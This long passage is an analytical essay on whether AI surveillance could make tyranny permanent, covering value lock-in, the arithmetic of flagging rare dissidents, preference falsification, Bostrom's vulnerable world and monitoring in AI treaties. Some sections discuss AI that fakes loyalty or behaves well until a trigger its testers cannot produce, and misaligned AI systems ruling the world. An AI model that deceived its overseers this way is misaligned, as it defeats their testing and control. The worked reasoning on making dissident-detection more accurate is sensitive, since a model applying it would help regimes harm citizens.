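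Forethought suggests that a dictatorship after AGI might not need surveillance. Most of its population would probably be AI, and its rulers could design those minds to support the regime. The rulers might also be able to choose the preferences of human children. If they were certain that nobody would ever rebel, they would have no reason to watch anyone. This is more speculative than the rest of the argument, and the regime would still have to control people born before it could choose children's preferences.

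### Feasibility and likelihood

Finnveden and colleagues state that their claim is about feasibility, not likelihood. If AGI exists, if people can align it with a chosen goal, and if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and arm an institution to pursue that goal, the institution could do so for at least millions of years. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could survive that long by stagnating. They think it more likely than not that one could last trillions of years, unless alien civilisations intervene.

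Finnveden and colleagues discuss only briefly whether anyone would build such an institution. Some rulers have wanted lasting influence. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop the worship of every Egyptian god except one, but the old practices gradually returned after his death. They also point out that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. A chance of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over 1,000 years. However, this argument does not make totalitarianism more likely than other stable arrangements, such as a democracy with an unbreakable constitution.

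Later work has added ways lock-in might happen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, leaving institutions little time to react. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Two governments could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. People might use neuroscience to make their own beliefs, or their children's, very hard to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think rapid growth could make a world government more likely, either because one country outgrows all the others or because the major powers agree to one.

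Lock-in can also happen without a ruler. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. In the model, values can converge on a consensus that serves most or all groups badly, and the loop may be harder to escape than one person's fixed habits. The risk grows when a few highly connected people influence many others. These results come from a mathematical model, not from observing a society. If something similar happened in reality, a ban on surveillance would not prevent it, because nobody in the model needs to watch or punish anyone.

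### How decades could turn into forever

A regime could become permanent in stages. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that first makes itself secure for a few decades, then uses that time to make itself secure for a few hundred years, and so on. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A regime could last forever if its risk of collapse fell quickly enough. Suppose the risk is 2% a year for the first 20 years, 1% a year for the next 20, and continues to halve every 20 years. The yearly risks then add up to a finite total, and the regime has about a 45% chance of never collapsing. If the risk halved every 50 years instead, the chance would be about 13%.

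A regime could last forever only if its collapse rate fell quickly enough. If the rate were inversely proportional to the regime's age, a regime twice as old would be half as likely to fall in a given year. The yearly risks would still add up without limit, so the regime would certainly fall eventually, though it might take a very long time. Becoming more secure with age is therefore not enough to make a regime permanent. It would have to keep finding improvements that cut its remaining risk by a large fraction, and AGI is the main reason to think this possible.

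### Alignment, rivals and rulers who change their minds

Nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that AI agents can only simulate loyalty to the nation or the party, so a regime that depends on such loyalty cannot get it from them. Tests might not distinguish simulated loyalty from real loyalty. Finnveden and colleagues themselves describe an AI that behaves well until it sees something its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number, which are hard to find but easy to check. They hope researchers will learn to read an AI's goals from its internal computations.

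They also argue that lock-in requires only an easier version of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. The AI's goals would only have to be close to the founders' own. A dominant institution could also forbid competing systems, so it could use AI that was slow, expensive and exhaustively tested.

This last point applies only to an institution that is already dominant. A government that hoped to become dominant by using AI would have rivals, who could overtake it if it spent decades testing its systems. It would have to trust its AI with military power when it had the least time to check those systems.

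Finnveden and colleagues think a failure of alignment would more likely leave misaligned AI systems ruling the world than restore freedom. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a state that pursues its own survival and treats people as threats or inconveniences to be managed, under laws they cannot understand without AI assistance. Unsolved alignment is a good reason to doubt that a dictator's own values would last forever, but a weaker reason to expect people to regain control.

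The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone would achieve dominance in the first place. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he finds only one scenario that seems remotely capable of producing a permanent takeover, in which a single AI's abilities quickly exceed those of all humanity combined. He is sceptical of such sudden leaps. He also argues that immortality would not be enough for a permanent takeover, since many immortal beings could go on competing with each other.

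If an institution is not dominant, Finnveden and colleagues still explain how its goals could survive storage and learning, but not how the institution could survive its enemies. Forethought replies that a single country could lock in its own regime, and that this could last indefinitely if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of world power. It might keep that share if defence became much easier than attack, or if AI enforced a treaty between the powers. These routes are possible, but each depends on a further condition.

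New technology is more dangerous to a regime with rivals than to a dominant one. A dominant institution could adopt inventions first or ban them. A country with rivals cannot protect itself by stopping research, because other countries will continue theirs, so it must keep exposing its people and its AI systems to new ideas. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that a century of progress could happen in a decade, this pressure would be greatest just when a regime was trying to entrench itself.

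Rulers may also change their minds. Hanson points out that individuals, companies, cities and nations all change their values over time, and that software "consistently rots" even though it can be copied forever. Error correction answers only part of this objection, because software usually stops working well when its surroundings change or people modify it, and perfect copies do not help with either. Resets and supervision might help, but no one has tried them on an AI that governs.

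A dictator who lived longer might not keep the same opinions, or stay in power much longer. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that eliminating ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only about four years. Forethought imagines a more extreme case in which Stalin trains an AI to imitate his personality and fills the party leadership, the police and the army with copies. That would remove disloyal subordinates, provided the copies did not start competing with each other for power.

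A dictator who wanted his values to last could have an AI that obeyed whatever he ordered next, but then he, or anyone who gained control of him, could later loosen the regime. If the AI instead refused to depart from his original orders, he could not correct a mistake in them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution they could not later change. But a regime could become entrenched gradually, without anyone deciding on a single day to make it unchangeable. It could also last if its rulers remained free to change it but never chose to.

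### What the case for a ban needs

A regime could last a century without AGI. To do so, its collapse rate would have to fall to about a third of the rate for monarchies, or a seventh of the rate implied by the median autocracy. North Korea's regime has already lasted about three-quarters of a century. Several generations would live and die under such a regime, which is reason enough to try to prevent it. It could also count as a "grand challenge", MacAskill and Moorhouse's term, which can include any development that significantly changes how well even the next few decades go.

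Permanent rule requires much more: AGI, a good enough solution to alignment, and either dominance or a very stable balance of power. A regime that had all of these could probably manage without monitoring its citizens' opinions, and no one could enforce a ban against it. The claim that AI surveillance could make tyranny permanent is therefore weakest when applied to the regime's final, stable form.

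Surveillance matters more before AGI arrives. It could keep a regime in power until then, and the regime could then use AGI to entrench itself. Suppose AGI is 20 years away. A regime with the collapse rate implied by a median life of 14 years has a 37% chance of surviving until then. With a collapse rate of 2% a year, the chance is 67%. If surveillance lowered the rate that much, many more of today's autocracies would survive long enough to be able to use AGI in this way. The total number of autocracies would change less, because new autocracies so often replace those that fall.

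To become permanent, however, most of these regimes would have to survive until AGI and also either control some of the most advanced AI or have the protection of a state that did. The argument about permanence therefore applies mainly to the few governments that could lead in AGI, including democracies that might become authoritarian before it arrives. The argument that a regime could oppress people for a century still applies to any country.

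## Limits of surveillance: false alarms and distorted information

Surveillance can stop opposition early only if the police can tell who the opponents are. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that AI will never make this reliably possible across a whole population. A prediction system gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to set the threshold at which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police punish many innocent people and provoke a backlash, but if it is high, they miss real opponents, who can then organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the calibration dilemma and think better AI can shift it but never remove it.

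They accept that AI helps governments with narrower tasks, such as recognising a known suspect on camera or filtering posts with predictable wording. Their objection concerns searching through millions of ordinary people for opponents nobody yet suspects, which is the kind of search Amodei fears.

### Health codes and the end of zero-Covid

Anastasopoulos and Lian take their main evidence from China's zero-Covid policy, under which the government tried for nearly three years to stamp out every outbreak. Its Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they could travel, enter public places or leave home. They write that the system sent people into quarantine on false alarms, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling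 to a protest about a banking scandal.

That October, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. In November, crowds in many cities held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without any words to censor. In *The A4 Movement* (2023), Patricia Thornton counts protests in 21 provinces and on more than 200 campuses. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control at a sensitive moment, angers people, then abruptly loosens it and tries to repair the damage with propaganda.

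The episode is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma than they suggest. The health codes were designed to detect infection, and a system designed to find dissidents might make different mistakes and anger different people. If the Henan reports are right, officials there chose their targets on purpose, which they could also have done with a perfectly accurate system. Thornton also thinks the protests affected the timing of the reversal but were not its primary cause. The Communist Party then punished some of the protesters and stayed in power. It lost a policy to whiplash, but a regime would have to lose much more than that for surveillance to count as a failure.

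### Searching for 10,000 organisers

Anastasopoulos and Lian make an argument that doesn't depend on China. Serious opponents are rare, so even an accurate system will flag far more innocent people than opponents.

Suppose that 10,000 people in a country of 100 million are organising against the government, and that a surveillance system flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 9,900 organisers and about 999,900 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged are organisers. The table compares this with other cases.

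| System | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Organisers' share of those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check that catches 99% and wrongly flags 1% | 9,900 | 999,900 | 1.0% |
| One stricter check that catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.01% | 5,000 | 9,999 | 33% |
| Two independent checks, each like the one in the first row | 9,801 | 9,999 | 49.5% |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 9,801 | 499,950 | 1.9% |
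| Two independent checks after organisers adapt, so that each catches only 50% | 2,500 | 9,999 | 20% |

The stricter check illustrates the calibration dilemma. It spares about 990,000 innocent people but leaves 5,000 organisers free.

A second, independent check works much better than a stricter threshold. If it keeps 99% of the organisers on the list and clears 99% of the innocent people, it removes as many false alarms as the stricter threshold did and loses only 99 more organisers than the first check alone. A third such check would leave about 9,700 organisers and 100 innocent people on the list. Further checks can therefore lower the error rate of the system as a whole. Anastasopoulos and Lian's statement that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events is true for fixed error rates.

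Before AI, the second check would have needed people. Spending one working day on each of the million people flagged would occupy about 4,600 officers for a year, and a large police state could probably staff this. But organisers can act within weeks, and repeating the search every month would take about 55,000 officers. An AI system could read everything the state holds on each flagged person within hours and pass about 20,000 names to human investigators. If the checks are independent, AI review therefore removes most of the false-alarm problem.

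### Shared mistakes and organisers who adapt

Two AI systems that read the same records will probably make some of the same mistakes. Someone who runs a large choir may send hundreds of messages about meeting times, bring strangers together and complain about the city council. If one model mistakes that for political organising, another may too. If a tenth of the people whom the first check wrongly flags have records that would mislead any model, about 100,000 innocent people would stay on the list however many models reviewed it.

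Researchers have found shared mistakes of this kind in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three leading companies' models on forecasts of the same 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer, so buying a better second model may not make it more independent of the first.

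None of these studies tested models on finding dissidents. A government could make its checks more independent by using different evidence for each. For example, it could have one system analyse messages and then send an officer to question the neighbours. The officer's mistakes would be less likely to match the model's, but the government would again be paying for human work.

Organisers also change their behaviour once they know what the police look for. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to use coded language, leave their phones at home and meet in person. If this cut each check's detection rate to 50%, a system that required two independent checks to flag a person would find only a quarter of the organisers, but it would still flag as many innocent people as before.

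In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law describes how Chinese internet users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones to get past censors. AI tools do the first scan, but human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases. Law says it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced China's public security spending. A Taiwanese institute estimated that spending at 1.33 trillion yuan for 2019, more than the official military budget.

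Repression can also spoil the data that AI learns from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. When people censor themselves, they leave fewer examples of dissent to train a model on. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, Yang found that AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a government would need it most. Adding more data did not easily solve the problem, though data from freer countries helped. Law doubts that foreign data helps much, because people on Western platforms do not write like people evading Chinese censors.

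However, organisers who avoid surveillance by leaving their phones at home and speaking only to trusted friends cannot easily recruit thousands of strangers. The state may therefore prevent a mass movement without identifying the people who would have led it. The protesters who held up blank sheets of paper avoided this problem because strangers could understand and copy the gesture without planning together, but organisers cannot count on finding such a symbol every time.

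### Governments that accept punishing innocent people

A government faces the calibration dilemma only if it has something to lose by punishing innocent people, and some rulers have punished them knowingly. In *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), Gregory, Schröder and Sonin model a dictator who has poor information about his enemies, and conclude that he will kill and imprison people he knows may be harmless. They compared the model with records of Stalin's three major repressions from formerly secret Soviet archives. In their account, inaccurate information leads to more repression. More accurate surveillance might then both reduce the number of victims and make the dictator safer.

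Even very inaccurate lists can frighten people into obedience. In the example with one check, fewer than 1% of the people flagged are organisers, but that percentage matters little to someone deciding whether to become one, because doing so would raise their own chance of being flagged from 1% to 99%. False alarms would weaken this deterrent only if they became so common that staying out of politics gave people little protection.

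The backlash also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Arresting a million people would enrage their families, but slowing their internet connections, refusing them train tickets or having the police call to warn them would cause much less anger. The government could save arrests for the few thousand people with the highest scores. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the threshold as a trigger for coercion, but a government can set several thresholds, with a harsher response at each.

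Governments can also get people used to broad repression. *Normalization of Censorship* (Tony Zirui Yang, 2025) presents evidence from China that censoring non-political material makes censorship seem more normal and less severe, which reduces public resistance to it. This suggests that broader censorship doesn't always provoke a backlash. A government can also impose the harshest system on only part of its population. *The CCP After the Zero-Covid Fail* (2023) distinguishes the highly coercive surveillance in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, from the trust-based control in the rest of China. People elsewhere have less reason to protest about false alarms that rarely affect them.

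Iran shows that a regime can survive even when surveillance fails to control the population. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The regime survived because it had enough people willing to shoot at the crowds and brought in foreign militias. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

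Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible. They are probably right, but a regime could make many mistakes and still last a century. Two independent checks would miss 199 of the 10,000 organisers. Whether those 199 threaten the regime depends on how many others would follow them, and it may be that neither they nor the ruler knows that number.

### The dictator's dilemma

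Rulers had trouble learning what their subjects thought long before AI. In *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe writes that a dictator can command worship but cannot tell whether it is sincere. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent Nero all their prizes for the lyre, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe argues that the more people fear a ruler, the less they reveal to him, and so the more reason he has to feel insecure.

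Scott Gehlbach and three colleagues turned this argument into a mathematical model in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2024). They begin with the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu, who addressed a crowd in Bucharest in December 1989, apparently expecting support. The crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

In the model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular one sometimes receives it too, and more often in a more repressive state. Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular. If fear is slight and an unpopular ruler would receive public support only 10% of the time, then seeing support raises the chance that he is popular to 87%. If fear is strong and an unpopular ruler would receive it 90% of the time, seeing support raises that chance only to 43%.

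The ruler then decides whether to deploy his security forces, which costs less in a more repressive state because the forces are already in place. The opposition sees his choice and decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not deployed them. Gehlbach and colleagues find three patterns when the public appears supportive:

- In a mildly repressive state, the opposition believes the cheers and does not challenge the ruler.
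- In a moderately repressive state, the ruler may bet that the cheers are sincere while the opposition bets that they are not. He sometimes loses, as Ceauşescu did.
- In a very repressive state, nobody trusts the cheers, so the ruler deploys his forces whether he needs them or not, and survives.

Wintrobe's conclusion that power makes a dictator less secure therefore does not hold for the harshest regimes in this model. They stay in power, but their ignorance leads them to spend resources keeping forces ready against threats that may not exist.

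If a ruler could use AI to learn privately whether he was popular, he could deploy his forces only when he needed them. This would save a very repressive ruler money, but it would help a moderately repressive one more, because he would no longer have to risk losing power. AI surveillance might therefore do most to prolong regimes that are not yet fully totalitarian.

Measuring a population's mood is easier than finding organisers, because discontent can be common. Suppose a system misjudges one person in ten in a country of 100 million. If 40% of people dislike the government, it will label 42% of the population disloyal. If 60% do, it will label 58% disloyal. The ruler could easily distinguish these situations even though the system would be wrong about ten million people. False alarms therefore do little to prevent AI from being used as a secret opinion poll, although they make it much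 harder to pick out rare opponents.

The government would still need to test such a poll on people whose real opinions it knew, and it would know few of them if people were afraid to speak openly. If fear increased and more critics learned to sound loyal, the system might show support growing. The ruler would then mistake feigned loyalty for real support, as Nero did, despite having more data.

Officials can also distort the results. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that local officials may hide alerts when their superiors want stability and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance, while companies exaggerate the reliability of what they sell. AI could help the central government bypass local officials by reading citizens' complaints directly. The government would then depend on whoever ran the central system, and a security agency that wants a larger budget has a reason to find more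 threats.

### Preference falsification and sudden revolutions

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, 16 months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the shah's position was very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the shah would survive. Early in 1917 Lenin told an audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution.

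Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, in which people publicly express a political preference that differs from their private one. In his model, they weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say against the discomfort of pretending. Joining the opposition becomes more attractive as more people join it, so each person has a threshold of public opposition at which they will stop pretending.

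This can make a revolution sudden. Suppose ten people all dislike the government. Two of them would protest if one other person did. The third would need two others, the fourth three, and so on up to the tenth, who would need nine. Nobody wants to go first, so the government appears to have unanimous support. Then one of the first two becomes angry enough to protest alone. The other joins, then the third person, and soon all ten are protesting. If the third person had needed three others instead of two, the protest would have stopped at two people. An observer could hardly have told the two groups apart beforehand.

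A surveillance system that looks for organisers may miss an uprising that has none. Kuran describes how the February 1917 revolution began in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, with people queuing for food, 20,000 workers locked out of a large industrial complex, off-duty soldiers looking for distraction and women marching to celebrate Women's Day. They formed a crowd that brought down the monarchy within four days. No tightly organised leadership had planned the revolution, so the police could not have prevented it by arresting planners.

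In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran says that we could see such upheavals coming if people's preferences "were written on their foreheads". AI that inferred private opinions would come close to this. Experiments would have to show how accurately it can do so, but even perfect knowledge of opinions would not predict the day of an uprising. In the example, all ten people held the same opinion of the government, and the outcome depended on one person's threshold. The ruler would at least learn that the country was ready for revolt. He could then make concessions, or arrest the people most likely to protest early. Arresting the person who was waiting for two others would have stopped the protest in the example at two people.

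Knowledge of hidden discontent would also be dangerous to the ruler. Kuran argues that exposing such discontent can itself start a revolution once enough people are ready to join one. If an AI system found that 70% of the population secretly opposed the government, the ruler would have to keep the result from the public and from his own officers and officials, many of whom might also be hiding their opposition. If the result leaked, the government's secret opponents would learn that they were in the majority.

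AI that could read private opinions might also weaken people's reasons to pretend. In Kuran's model, people feign loyalty because they benefit from appearing loyal. If the police punished people for opinions they had never voiced, silence would no longer protect them, and some might decide they had less to lose by protesting. A careful ruler could avoid this by punishing only what people did and hiding how much he knew about their opinions. But Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that governments also benefit when people believe AI sees everything, because people then censor themselves even when nobody is watching. A ruler who advertised that power would frighten more people into silence but make it harder to convince them that silence kept them safe.

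## The opposing argument that surveillance prevents catastrophe

Fear of catastrophe can also be a reason to want more surveillance. If a small group could kill millions of people with an engineered virus, the police would have to find the group before it acted, and they might have to start looking without a particular suspect. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments might respond to such threats with intense surveillance, and that this overcorrection could lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines the case for accepting that danger.

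### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People cannot un-invent a technology, so they can never put a ball back.

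His main example is the atomic bomb, which requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, but physicists did not know in advance that a bomb would need them. Suppose a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. No government could have removed all the glass and metal, and sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom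 counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade, so devastation need not be an existential catastrophe.

He describes four ways in which a technology could do this, and surveillance would not help equally with all of them:

- Mass destruction could become easy for individuals or small groups, as with the home-made atomic bomb. Surveillance matters most in this case.
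- Powerful states could gain a strong incentive to attack, for example if whoever launched nuclear missiles first could escape retaliation. Bostrom thinks domestic surveillance might make this worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control over their populations.
- Millions of people could each do slight damage that adds up, as in a much more severe version of global warming. Governments can usually punish polluters afterwards, so they don't need to watch everyone.
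- A technology could cause a disaster by accident. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged one of the ingredients. Watching the public would not have corrected their calculations.

The case for watching everyone therefore depends mostly on the possibility that mass destruction will become easy. Bostrom considers other remedies but finds them too weak. Ending all invention would be unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. Delaying particular technologies would postpone the danger. Changing people's motives would help little, since one person might be enough to cause a disaster. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

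That leaves global governance and preventive policing, in which states intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. The world would need both if one attacker could start a pandemic that killed billions, because any state that refused to police its population would endanger all the others.

### Constant monitoring and its dangers

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects, and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people check the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone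 would take less than 1% of world economic output.

This system would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easy weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose the system flagged only people who failed two independent checks, each of which caught 99% of these people and wrongly caught 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 7,840 of them and 800,000 innocent people, or roughly a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support imprisoning people at that ratio. But the system would still miss about 160 people, each of whom could destroy a city.

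A dictator can survive failing to detect 160 opponents, so a system reliable enough to prevent this kind of catastrophe would probably be more than reliable enough for political repression. However, somebody assembling a known weapon may be easier to recognise than somebody organising a protest.

Bostrom himself names several dangers. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life. People who knew they were being recorded might become guarded and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to show that another system worked better.

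Bostrom also argues that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk. He suggests designing the system so that it works only if several independent parties give permission. He adds that a carefully designed system might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic, and that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

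### Whether Bostrom advocates it

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom is recommending this. The Next Web (2019) listed a surveillance state and a single world government among his remedies, though it noted that he did not endorse the hypothesis as correct. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that it provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he declines to say whether they do. He suggests it might be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological materials and vetting laboratory staff.

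He therefore does not call for anyone to build the Panopticon, but he argues that people should view surveillance more favourably than they would without his hypothesis. In his summary for policymakers, he writes that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He develops the case for surveillance at length and spends little time on the case against it, because he considers its dangers already well known.

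### Remedies that could be worse than the threat

Caplan had warned about such remedies in 2008, in a passage from his chapter that he quoted on Econlib. He describes how "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for a world government, which then leads to totalitarianism. He writes that the history of totalitarianism shows the value of moderation and inaction, and that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while those that waged "total war" on it often starved.

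In his warning, Caplan assumes that worries about catastrophe are overblown. Of the dangers in the 2008 volume, only nuclear war worried him. Inaction would be reckless if people could make city-destroying weapons at home, but nobody can do that yet, and a government that wanted more power could exaggerate the danger. 80,000 Hours reports that Caplan's concern extends to widespread surveillance. It thinks the world may need strong international institutions to manage catastrophic risks, but admits that it does not know how to weigh this against the risk that totalitarians would capture those institutions.

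Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), argues that Bostrom's remedy would fail even if preventing existential catastrophe were all that mattered. A global surveillance state would have to keep itself in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, suppress inventions that threatened its position and develop dangerous weapons of its own. It also might not use its power to reduce risks, since governments can favor small, politically active groups, as almost every country does by keeping farm subsidies that economists consider wasteful. Tabarrok prefers rapid technological progress, which could produce defenses such as cheap vaccines or better protective equipment.

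Bostrom's defenders replied in the comments that he analyses surveillance without advocating it. They also pointed out that a black ball of this kind devastates civilisation by default, so assuming one exists already means assuming that protective equipment will not be enough. Tabarrok answered that this makes surveillance necessary only by definition. The definition gives no reason to think such a technology is likely.

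Another commenter raised a better objection to relying on antidotes, arguing that inventing a vaccine at the same time as a virus would not make anyone safe, because an attacker needs to release the virus only once while the vaccine has to reach people all over the world. The commenter also suggested that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only during a limited, dangerous period. Tabarrok replied that this would require a reliable way to take the surveillance powers back afterwards. Bostrom does not offer one, and he quotes a warning that such a system would be difficult to dismantle.

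### Monitoring chips and monitoring people

Tabarrok accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons technology and might restrain other very dangerous technologies. Recent proposals for AI start from that model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, part of the safety camp.

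Their treaty would require any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and would have to show inspectors their code and data. Runs below 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week, would need no approval.

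Bostrom proposed in 2019 that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that customers could not buy their own synthesis machines.

The treaty would also ban some AI research, a ban that is harder to verify by counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible verification mechanisms. Some examine code or chips, but others watch people through interviews, polygraphs, sting operations, intercepted communications and monitoring software on work devices. Another would scan everything users type into AI models, and everything the models produce, for signs of banned research.

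| Target | What inspectors see | Who is affected | Possible misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | Location, number and use of chips | Owners of large clusters | Denying computing power to opponents |
| Large training runs | Code, training data and amount of computation | AI developers | Blocking rivals or misusing personal data |
| DNA synthesis | Orders and customers | Laboratories and companies | Tracking or obstructing scientists |
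| AI researchers | Work, interviews and perhaps private messages | Thousands to tens of thousands of people | Spying on critics |
| Use of AI models | Prompts and answers | Everyone who uses AI on monitored chips | Searching for dissenters |
| High-tech Panopticon | Nearly everything people say and do | Everyone | Complete political control |

A government could use a register of chips to shut down a company it disliked, but the register would not reveal which citizens opposed the government. Inspecting training runs comes closer to watching people, because the training data may include medical or banking records. The draft treaty would forbid inspectors from removing such data and require their access to it to be logged.

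Scanning all prompts would be mass surveillance even if the only aim were to find illegal AI research, because it would cover everyone who used the models, without individual suspicion. Scher suggests that software could do the scanning and pass cases to humans only when necessary, but the freedom tag works the same way. Many AI companies already scan for prohibited uses. Scher expects little difficulty in adding AI research to the list, but a government could probably add political dissent just as easily.

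Scher acknowledges that without adequate safeguards, people could misuse some of these mechanisms for political repression. Scher and colleagues argue that continuing on the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They also mention that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. This shows that governments can obtain such powers, but it doesn't show that they will use them well.

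Under the treaty, the United States and China would remain separate states, each with a veto, so it would not create the kind of world government Caplan feared. Together, though, they would have great power over everyone else's AI. Governments could also keep using existing AI models, including for surveillance, so the treaty would not replace a surveillance ban.

### A ban that allows inspections

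A ban could permit the inspection of equipment and forbid the surveillance of populations with wording such as this:

> No government may use AI, or have others use it, to collect or analyse information about identifiable people across all or a large part of a population without individual suspicion. Governments may inspect AI chips, data centres, large training runs and orders for synthetic DNA. They may not read people's private communications or exchanges with AI models for this purpose, or use inspection records for any other purpose.

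This would rule out both the freedom tag and the scanning of all prompts. The safety camp would lose the monitoring of AI model use, which Scher considers one of the best ways to check declared organisations. Inspectors could instead look at chips' power consumption and memory use, or allow chips to run only approved models. Scher thinks that power and memory data could not easily identify most kinds of banned research, and that nobody can yet reliably establish which models are incapable of such research.

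AI researchers would need separate protection because they number only in the tens of thousands, too few to count as a large part of a population. The ban could limit routine monitoring to their work and require a warrant for their private communications. American nuclear power plants already have full-time inspectors, who do not monitor the staff at home.

This limit would have to be lowered as technology improved. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to remain equally effective. Some advances come faster, and the transformer design alone reduced the computation needed roughly sevenfold. If this continued, ordinary computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that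 anyone could monitor all these computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

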